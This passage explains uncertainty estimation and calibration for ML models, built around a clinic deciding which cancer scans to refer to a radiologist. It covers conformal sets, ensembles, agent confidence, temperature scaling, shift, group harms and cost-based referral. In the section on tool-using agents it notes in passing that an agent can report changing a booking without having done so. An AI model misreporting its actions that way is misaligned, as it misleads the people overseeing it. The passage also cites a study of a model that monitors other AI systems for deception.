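Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a number. Developers first choose an error rate α, such as 0.1, and then follow these steps:

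1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, run the model and compute s = 1 − (the probability it gave to the correct answer).
3. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest value. If k is larger than n, let q be 1.
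4. For a new case, include in the set every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.62. The set for a new scan then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A scan with a 0.9 probability of cancer gets the set {cancer}, and one with a 0.55 probability gets {cancer, no cancer}. If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, at least 90 percent of the sets will contain the true answer on average.

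A better model can produce an empty set. If q were 0.3, an answer would need a probability of at least 0.7, and neither diagnosis for the scan at 0.55 would qualify. An empty set is also a sign of doubt, although it may puzzle an operator who hasn't been warned about it. Some versions always include the most probable answer, so the set is never empty.

The method works with any model and needs no retraining, but it uses up labelled cases, which matters for a hospital that has only 132. With two categories and q at 0.62, a scan gets both answers when its confidence score is 0.62 or less, so the sets rank scans no better than the confidence score does. Their advantage is that the threshold comes from data instead of a guess. With fifty possible diagnoses, a set also gives the specialist a shortlist. Jiménez and colleagues add that conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic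 uncertainty, so a set with both diagnoses would not show whether the scan resembled A or B.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The advice for scans A and B is sound only if the two terms of the entropy equation measure what their names suggest. Several recent papers dispute that they do, partly because researchers don't agree on definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine that only two models still fit the data, one certain the answer is yes and the other certain it is no. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value. But some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and for them it is close to zero because the data have ruled out all but two. Others define it by the case's distance from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

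Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data the developer collects. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others call it epistemic because fitting a curve could remove it.

Even with agreed definitions, aleatoric and epistemic estimates may be hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Mucsányi and others found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the two estimates across a wide range of methods. Some correlation is expected, since unusual cases may also be ambiguous. At 0.999, however, the two estimates rank the cases almost identically, so an operator learns nothing more from the second. In the same experiments, aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about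 as well as epistemic estimates, which are meant for that purpose.

Jiménez and colleagues find a more specific fault. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them, Waegeman, also co-wrote the standard introduction to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They generated artificial data in which one region had almost no noise but followed a complicated curve. An ensemble's members all smoothed over the curve in roughly the same way. Because the members agreed, the epistemic estimate was too low. Their predictions also missed the data, and the ensemble counted these errors as noise, so the aleatoric estimate was too high.

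The same fault could mislead the operator about scan A. Suppose the scan does show whether the patch is a cyst or a tumour, but none of the five members has learned to tell them apart. They all give 0.5, so the equation classes the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. The operator then orders a biopsy for the woman, although a good radiologist could have told from the scan which it was.

Ensembles also miss part of the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having limited data. All the members train on the same patients, so their spread does not show how the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 new data sets and trained ten models on each. The predictions of these 200 models varied more than those of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The problem may be worse in large networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement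 in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the epistemic estimate vanishes as the network grows.

Developers can train the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The epistemic part learns to predict the model's errors, and the aleatoric part learns to predict how ambiguous the labels are, for example from disagreement among the people who labelled the data. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The method needs a record of ambiguity, which a hospital that stores one diagnosis per scan doesn't have.

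Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, reply to the complaint about definitions. Mucsányi is a co-author of this paper too. They define epistemic uncertainty as the avoidable error one should expect from the deployed model, averaged over every version of the truth that the data still allow. For squared error it has two parts:

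epistemic uncertainty = (variance of the plausible truths) + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Suppose a model predicts an average hospital stay of 7 days, but the values of the true average that are consistent with the data have a mean of 5 days and a variance of 1. The model's epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (7 − 5)² = 5. An ensemble whose members all predicted 7 days would estimate this uncertainty as 0.

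Wizgall and colleagues combined real input data with outcomes they had generated themselves, so they could compute the correct values. They compared 17 methods on 13 such data sets. Most methods followed the variance more closely than the full quantity because they did not capture the model's bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The result supports the distinction, but it also confirms much of what Jiménez and colleagues had said about the estimates.

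Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the two terms are useful for describing roughly what a method is for, and for choosing which new examples to label for training. Disagreement among the members is fairly good evidence that the model lacks knowledge, but their agreement is only weak evidence that it has enough. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately. An operator who only has to choose which scans to refer can use the total uncertainty, which is 1 bit for both A and B, and leave the specialist to find out why the model was unsure.

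### Confidence in a language model's answer

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. It writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The simplest estimate of how likely an answer is multiplies the token probabilities together. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so long answers score low even when every token was likely. Taking the tenth root removes the effect of length and gives 0.9 again. Both estimates need only one run of the model, but some companies do not release their models' token probabilities.

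Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split its probability between "pneumonia" and "It's pneumonia", which mean the same thing. Sampling methods avoid this by asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree. In one version, semantic entropy, a second model groups the answers by meaning and a program computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean pneumonia and three mean bronchitis, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. This takes more computation because the model must generate ten answers instead of one.

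Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the current response or action is correct. A related method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Both methods take little compute, and any model that can hold a conversation can state its confidence as a number. Lin and colleagues warn that models tend to give high, rounded figures.

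The entropy equation is of little use for a deployed language model. The model has one set of weights, so the mutual information is zero and all its uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Some researchers address this by training several small add-on modules for one model and treating them as an ensemble.

Researchers usually compare these methods by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC measures only the order of the confidences, so a model that gave 0.99 to all its correct answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would score 1.

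Sampling has done well in recent tests on single questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), which tested the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the sampling method SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of 0.80 on one data set, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.58 for the average entropy of its tokens. But BSDetector, which also uses sampled answers, scored 0.45, worse than guessing. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic Density, which measures how closely sampled answers match the given one in meaning, had the best score in the basic setting, 0.87. The probability of the whole answer reached 0.80 with far less computation. The extra runs needed for sampling were clearly worthwhile with the small model, but the case for them is weaker with the larger one.

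### Agents that act in many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates can give an operator a warning before the agent finishes. They gave difficult research questions to five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, allowed up to 80 searches and page visits per question, and asked for a confidence figure at every step.

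The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, while the best measure based on token probabilities averaged about 0.70. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times with every model and measured agreement between the runs for two of the models. On web research, stated confidence did better than agreement, but on expert exam questions a form of semantic entropy did better than stated confidence for both models.

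Halfway through a task, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. At the next step it found the right man, and its confidence rose to 85 percent and then 95. A rule that stopped the agent at low confidence would have ended the run just before it succeeded. On the main web benchmark, 87 percent of runs included at least one such change of direction. Li and colleagues found it more effective to let the agent finish, then restart it if its final confidence was low.

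Lin and colleagues obtained much worse results by pooling the estimates from every step. Their agents did household tasks in a simulated home, with a limit of 50 steps, and stated at each step how likely they were to succeed. The AUROC was 0.53 for one small model and 0.29 for another, so the second was usually more confident in runs that failed. A formula that used only the number of steps taken so far scored 0.76 and 0.77, because successful runs ended early while failing ones continued towards the limit. In a question-answering task with short runs, the step count was almost useless for predicting success, and the confidence stated by a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than the formula. A developer who compares an agent's estimates only with random guessing could therefore conclude that the agent can judge its own chances, even when a step count would predict success equally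 well.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the same families of methods on agents that use tools, such as airline customer service agents. They ran five models on four sets of tasks and repeated each task three times to measure agreement.

| What the estimate uses | Extra cost per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | one more call | 0.69 |
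| Agreement in the actions taken | three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement in the final message | three more runs | 0.60 |

The first three averages overstate performance because they count only the best-scoring of several variants for each model and set of tasks. Agreement in the final message had only one variant. A developer would have to choose a variant in advance, and the choice can greatly affect the result. For one model handling telecom requests, the AUROC was 0.73 with one way of combining token probabilities across steps and 0.23 with another. Of the 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Self-assessment also varied by model, and the AUROC for P(True) on the airline tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Some sets contained as few as 50 tasks, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

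The final message is a weak guide because an agent can report that it changed a booking without having done so. Comparing the actions works better, but an agent can't safely repeat an action such as cancelling a real customer's flight, so the extra runs need a simulated copy of the system. Bouchard and Chauhan also scored only completed runs, so their results don't show whether any of these estimates could be used to stop a harmful action in time. They recommend checking a method on the model and task in question before relying on it as a safeguard.

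## Whether stated confidence matches actual errors

Developers test an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with the model's errors on cases whose answers they know. They can check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct predictions, and ranking, which is whether wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A model can have either property without the other. An operator who has to choose which scans to refer depends mainly on ranking.

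### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90 percent confidence, and 820 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 8 percentage points. Chance is an implausible explanation for the gap, because a model that was right 90 percent of the time would usually get between about 880 and 920 predictions right.

Most models give many different confidence scores, so developers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

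ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. If the model made only these 1,000 predictions, the ECE is |0.82 − 0.90| = 0.08. If it made another 1,000 perfectly calibrated predictions in other bins, the ECE falls to 0.04, though the first 1,000 are as overconfident as before.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. If a model gives 90 percent confidence at two hospitals but is right 98 percent of the time at one and 82 percent at the other, its ECE is 0 when each hospital contributes the same number of patients. ECE also depends on where the developers draw the bins, especially when the test set is small.

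The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the example, each right prediction contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

Brier score = (820 × 0.01 + 180 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.154

Lower is better. If the model had stated 82 percent, its score would have been 0.148. (Some papers add up the squared differences for both categories, which doubles these figures.)

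Overconfidence became a prominent topic after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but often worse calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for an old five-layer design. They explain that once a large network has learned to classify almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. But *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

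### Measuring ranking

A model that gives every case 90 percent confidence and is wrong on 10 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing among cases because it is always the same. The table compares this model with one that makes the same number of errors in 1,000 cases but uses two levels of confidence.

| | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 for all 1,000 | 0.98 for 800, 0.58 for 200 |
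| Errors | 100 | 16 in the 800, 84 in the 200 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Errors caught by referring 200 cases | 20 on average | 84 |

Researchers also use the AUROC for errors with language models. Ties count as half, so the first model scores 0.50. The two models have the same ECE but different Brier scores, because the Brier score improves with both calibration and how well a model separates likely errors from unlikely ones.

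A risk-coverage curve also shows ranking. The model handles only the cases it is most confident about, and the curve plots its error rate on them against the share it handles. With two levels of confidence, the error rate is 10 percent if the model handles every case and 2 percent if it handles the most confident 80 percent. With one level, the error rate stays near 10 percent whatever share it handles. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the model handles and is unrelated to prediction sets.

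A smaller area under the curve is better, but an accurate model gets a small area even if it ranks its errors badly. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, therefore subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give at the same accuracy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model that looks for misbehaviour, such as deception, in other AI systems. In one setting, the model was right 81 percent of the time and its area was 0.102, much larger than the 0.019 that a perfect ranking would have given.

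A clinic cannot use any of these summaries to determine how low a confidence score should be before it refers a case. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues make this point about AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. They trained a detector to flag the mistakes of a model that reads handwritten digits. The model misread about 3 percent of 1,000 test images, and the detector flagged 2.6 percent of the images. But the correlation between flags and errors was only 0.48, which implies that the detector missed about half of the errors and that about half of its flags were false alarms.

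### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each category before turning the scores into probabilities. Developers divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T:

probability of category k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, but the largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers don't change. Developers choose the T that gives the known answers in a held-out set the highest overall probability, which takes a fraction of a second. In the example of 1,000 predictions, a T of about 1.45 lowers the confidence from 90 to 82 percent. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting T alone reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

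For a yes-or-no prediction, the order of the cases doesn't change either. With two categories, confidence depends only on the size of the log-odds, ignoring the sign:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|log-odds| / T))

Larger log-odds always mean higher confidence, whatever the value of T. Take three scans with log-odds for cancer of 2.2, −3 and 0.5.

| Log-odds | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
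|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

If the radiologist has time to review only one of the three scans, she will review the last one both before and after scaling. When the number of reviews is fixed, temperature scaling therefore changes no referrals and catches no additional errors. It can change referrals at a clinic that refers every scan below a fixed score. With a cutoff of 0.8, the clinic would refer one scan before scaling and two after.

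With three or more categories, changing the temperature can change which patient the model is more confident about. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and −10 for one patient and 2, 0 and 0 for another. At T = 1 the model is less confident about the first patient, at 0.73 compared with 0.79. At T = 2 it is more confident about the first patient, at 0.62 compared with 0.58. The higher temperature shifts probability to both of the second patient's less likely categories, but almost none to the first patient's third category, because its logit is so low.

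### What conformal coverage does not promise

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which temperature scaling lacks, but the guarantee applies only to the average over all patients. If developers set the error rate at 10 percent, coverage of 95 percent for four fifths of the patients and 70 percent for the rest would satisfy it exactly:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The guarantee can also be weakest for the cases that a clinic doesn't refer. Suppose a yes-or-no model returns both answers for 30 of every 100 scans and a single answer for the other 70. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so 90 percent coverage overall means that 60 of the 70 single answers are right. The other 10 are wrong, which is an error rate of 14 percent among the scans that the clinic would leave with the operator.

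Developers can give every group its own guarantee by calculating a separate threshold from that group's calibration cases, but this requires enough cases from each group. With eight cases and an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight values. No such value exists, so every prediction set for that group has to include every possible diagnosis.

If the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer applies. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested alarms meant to detect when a robot was about to fail at a task. On unfamiliar tasks, alarms set with two conformal methods met their targets in far fewer runs than alarms set with another method, Learn-then-Test. Learn-then-Test sets no alarm threshold if the calibration data can't support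 the target. This may be inconvenient for an operator, but it is better than an alarm that misses its target without anyone knowing.

### Errors the model is sure about

Suppose a model makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases, and a clinic refers the 2,000 cases where the model is most uncertain. These include 210 of the errors, which is a good result because a fifth of the cases contain 70 percent of the errors. The other 90 errors are among the 8,000 cases the clinic didn't refer.

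Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors. If its average confidence on the 8,000 cases were 98.9 percent, it should get about 90 of them wrong. Avoiding those errors would require checking every case. Errors are more worrying when they come from a fault that makes the model overconfident for a whole class of patients, and such faults have several common causes.

A model's stated confidence can be unreliable when an input is unlike its training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then tested them on images that contained no digits. Most of the methods they compared for estimating uncertainty still gave high confidence.

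Shin and Kim explain part of the reason. One of their networks represents each image as 768 numbers, which its last layer converts to category scores and then to a single confidence score. For any image, those 768 numbers can change slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on the confidence score. An image can therefore be unusual in ways that the score does not reflect.

Their remedy, CANARY, measures how far a new image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted category. It measures this distance using only the part of the 768 numbers that the main patterns in the training data don't explain, then combines it with the ordinary confidence score. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, and was only slightly worse in the other three. The gains were often small. For two versions of the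 same network, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the larger gain was for the version whose confidence scores had ranked errors less well.

### New equipment and new patients

A model's inputs can differ from its training data when a hospital replaces its scanners or when the model is used at a hospital with different patients. Researchers call this distribution shift. If the shift makes the model less accurate, a clinic would want the model's confidence to fall too, so that the referral rule sends more cases to the specialist.

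Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, where test data differ from training data. They used images, text and online advertising data, and applied 80 distortions to the images, such as blur at increasing strengths. Every method's estimates got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but did worse than other methods as the distortions grew, and on the advertising data it did worse than no correction. Ensembles performed best under shift on most tasks, and using five networks gave most of the benefit.

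In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite photographs with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Under moderate cloud, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from around 0.04 on clear images to above 0.2 for all but one network. Nearly all the errors in confidence were overconfidence. They conclude that a rule that uses confidence to decide which predictions to refer for review cannot catch those that are confidently wrong.

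Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles corrected the miscalibration. A third method, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Ovadia and colleagues got better results with ensembles, but they trained whole networks separately. The members of each ensemble in the satellite study shared one fixed network and differed only in a small final layer, so if the shared network makes an error on a cloudy image, that error affects every member.

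Simulated cloud also differs from real changes in data, such as those caused by a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested models on real changes, including different mammography machines, different tissue-staining methods, and chest X-rays from another hospital population. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Under these shifts, ensembles were better calibrated than single models, and models adapted from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. The best results came from ensembles of adapted foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

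For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues improved calibration under shift on every task by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, at about a tenth of its size. This probably worked because the unfamiliar pictures push the correction towards lower confidence. But the method often made calibration worse on familiar data, and it tended to harm ensembles. For a yes-or-no model corrected by temperature scaling, it would not change the order of referrals.

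A hospital can't rely on the supplier's tests to choose among these methods, because the method that does best in those tests is not much more likely than any other to do best on the hospital's own patients. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven ways of producing confidence scores for medical images, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. The correlation between the two rankings would have been close to 1 if they had stayed the same, but it averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons and was negative in 17 of them.

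Some methods adjust confidence according to how far each case is from the training data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applied this to systems that detect objects around a car. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary corrections barely improved calibration, while versions adjusted for distance did consistently better. Roschewitz and colleagues had earlier tried a similar adjustment, which helped considerably on mammograms from new machines, had little effect on several other tasks, and made calibration worse for some methods on tissue slides.

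Since no correction is dependable, a clinic also has to watch for the shift itself. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline regions of an image. Strong noise and blur reduced the quality of the outlines by 75 percent, while the AUROC for detecting errors from uncertainty fell only from 0.77 to 0.66. The uncertainty ranking was still of little use for referral, because most pixels were now wrong and a reviewer would have had to check nearly all of them. The paper recommends monitoring both average uncertainty and the AUROC on a small set of newly labelled cases.

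The new labels are essential because a clinic that watched only average uncertainty could seriously underestimate the damage. In the satellite study, confidence stayed too high as accuracy collapsed. A hundred recent cases with 90 percent confidence are enough to make a drop to 82 percent accuracy suspicious, since chance typically moves the result by about 3 points. Estimating AUROC takes far more cases, because a hundred cases with a 3 percent error rate contain only three errors to rank.

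### Shortcuts, and the groups they harm

A model that learned a shortcut can also be confidently wrong, even with familiar equipment and ordinary patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because many have not been diagnosed or treated.

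An overlay on the X-ray might expose the shortcut in a patient with a tube, but it has nothing to highlight in a patient without one. Adebayo and colleagues had the same difficulty with untagged images. The confidence score may not reveal the shortcut either.

Jones and colleagues tested what happens to such groups when a model handles only the cases it is confident about. They used five data sets, including chest X-rays, photographs of faces and online comments, and divided each into groups by the correct answer and the misleading feature. Average accuracy rose on all five as the model gave up more cases. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

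- On the faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for this group fell as the model became more selective. The more confident the model was about these people, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the X-rays, the comments and a set of bird photographs, accuracy for the group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model handled only half of the cases. But the next-worst group went from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

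Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the plain confidence score.

The mathematics behind this uses the margin, which is the model's confidence on a log-odds scale (0 is a pure guess), made positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A referral rule removes cases with margins near 0. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the model is right on 84 percent of the group, and removing every case with a margin between −1 and 1 raises this to 96 percent. If the curve is centred on −0.5, the same rule lowers accuracy from 31 to 18 percent, because it removes most of the right predictions and leaves many confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, being more selective raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50 percent and lowers it for one that starts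 below.

Developers can check for this by measuring calibration and ranking separately for each group, but correcting it is harder. They can fit a separate temperature for each group, which can change referrals even for a yes-or-no model. If two women both have a score of 0.90 but the model is overconfident about the second woman's group, a temperature of 1.45 for that group lowers her score to 0.82 and moves her ahead of the first woman in the queue for the radiologist. But the order within each group stays the same, so separate temperatures can't help where the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, as it was on the faces. The clinic also has to know which group a patient belongs to, and it can't know in advance who has "fluid but no tube" because it is using the model to find out who has fluid.

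The other option is to change the training, as Jones and colleagues did by minimising the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. The groups then started with similar accuracy, and being more selective improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on every data set. This method needs group labels for the training data, but not for new patients.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, treat calibration as a matter of degree that depends on how finely patients are grouped. If everyone is in a single group, the model only has to state the overall rate of disease. If each distinct set of inputs is its own group, the model has to give the true probability for each. They prove that a program that divides cases between a model and a person must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each does better. The more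 expert the person, the finer the calibration has to be. If a doctor relies on something the system can't observe, such as how a patient looks in the waiting room, no amount of data from the system's own inputs will be enough.

### Wrong labels and random audits

Errors in the training labels are harder to detect than any of these faults because the test labels can contain the same errors. Suppose a hospital's radiologists regularly overlooked one kind of small tumour and recorded those scans as clear. A model trained on these records learns to label such scans clear with high confidence. If the developers test it on records from the same hospital, they will count those predictions as correct, and the model will appear well calibrated.

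A mismatch between the label and the question can have a similar effect. When the model in *Just Ask Jev* was asked a general question about social bias that didn't explain what the bias label meant, its AUROC for errors was 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The 10% of answers it was most confident in were all wrong according to the labels. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, its AUROC was 0.85.

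The only direct way to learn about confident errors is to check some of the cases that nobody referred. In the example with 90 errors among 8,000 unflagged cases, a random audit of 400 would find four or five on average. About 85 errors would remain, but the audit would give a rough estimate of the total. If a new scanner tripled the number of errors, the same audit would find about 13, even if the confidence scores had not changed.

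A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If the clinic checked only 100 of the 8,000 cases, it would have about a one in three chance of finding no errors. If it checked 400 and found none, the 95 percent upper confidence limit would still be about 60 errors in the full 8,000. The sample also has to be random. Auditing the least confident of the unflagged cases would find more errors per hour of the radiologist's time, but the radiologist would learn little about the cases with a score of 0.97.

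An audit is only as reliable as the diagnoses it checks the model against. A radiologist who overlooks the same small tumours as the people who labelled the training data will agree with the model when it misses them. To find those errors, the clinic needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original scan, such as a biopsy or a cancer diagnosed later. Few doctors would biopsy a woman whose scan looks clear, so in most audited cases the clinic has to wait to see whether cancer appears.

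## Deciding which cases go to a specialist

The clinic in the running example refers every scan with a confidence score under 0.8 to a radiologist. By using this cutoff, the clinic treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious and assumes that the radiologist will do better than the model on the scans she receives.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

Most later work on referral starts from a rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the rule is that a classifier should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. A clinic that follows this rule refers a case when it expects to lose more by acting on the model's answer than by having the case reviewed.

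Suppose a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and a review by a specialist who is always right costs 0.5. The units don't matter, only the ratios. For a patient whose probability of disease is p:

- clearing her has an expected cost of 20p
- treating her has an expected cost of 1 − p
- referring her costs 0.5

Referring her has a lower expected loss than clearing her when 20p > 0.5, which means p > 0.025. It has a lower expected loss than treating her when 1 − p > 0.5, which means p < 0.5. The clinic should therefore refer every patient with a probability between 0.025 and 0.5.

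| Probability of disease | Cost if cleared | Cost if treated | Cost if referred | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | clear |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | treat |

The model is 97 percent confident that the patient at 0.03 is healthy, but she goes to the specialist because a missed diagnosis would do so much harm. The patient at 0.60 gets treatment without a review, although the model is only 60 percent confident, because unnecessary treatment does little harm. Uncertainty alone would give the second patient priority for review, since the entropy of that prediction is 0.97 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for the first.

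The rule gives the clinic's original cutoff of 0.8 when both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.2. When the two mistakes have unequal losses, the rule catches some confident errors that this cutoff would miss, but only errors of the kind with the larger loss. It refers a woman whom the model clears with a score of 0.97, but still treats one whom the model wrongly calls diseased with the same score.

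If the specialist can review only a fixed number of cases, the clinic should start with those where acting on the model has the highest expected cost. With these costs, the peak is at p = 1/21, or about 0.048, where clearing and treating both have an expected cost of 0.95. The radiologist would therefore start with a scan to which the model assigns about a 95 percent chance of being clear.

Calibration also matters more when one kind of error is worse than the other. Temperature scaling never changes the order of a yes-or-no model's cases when the clinic ranks them by confidence, but it can when the clinic ranks them by expected loss. For example, suppose a missed case has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Acting on the model then has an expected loss of 0.20 for a patient with a predicted probability of 0.01, and 0.40 for a patient with a predicted probability of 0.60, so the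 second patient should be reviewed first. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.55 and the expected losses to 0.91 and 0.45, so the first patient moves ahead of the second.

The probabilities especially need to be accurate near the cutoffs. If the model predicts a 2 percent risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 4 percent, the clinic clears people it should refer, even if errors elsewhere cancel this one in the overall average. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) proposes an audit that uses one sample to find such groups and a separate sample to test them. On synthetic health data, the audit found no overall error, but it found that predictions were too low for a group that made up a third of the patient-years and in which Black patients were overrepresented. The audit needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could run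 it on a supplier's model without seeing how the model works.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a plain confidence cutoff never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. In Doku's test on film recommendations, with later ratings held out, confidence based on the number of past ratings broke this condition as often as random numbers did, probably because tastes had changed. Doku advises checking the condition on held-out data before using any cutoff.

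### Learning when the specialist is right

Few specialists are always right. Suppose the radiologist misses one diseased patient in ten and raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in ten. The cost of referral then includes her mistakes:

0.5 + 20 × 0.1p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 1.9p

Referral now has the lowest expected loss only between about 0.033 and 0.138. The clinic should treat the patient at 0.30 straight away, because treatment has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 1.17 for a review.

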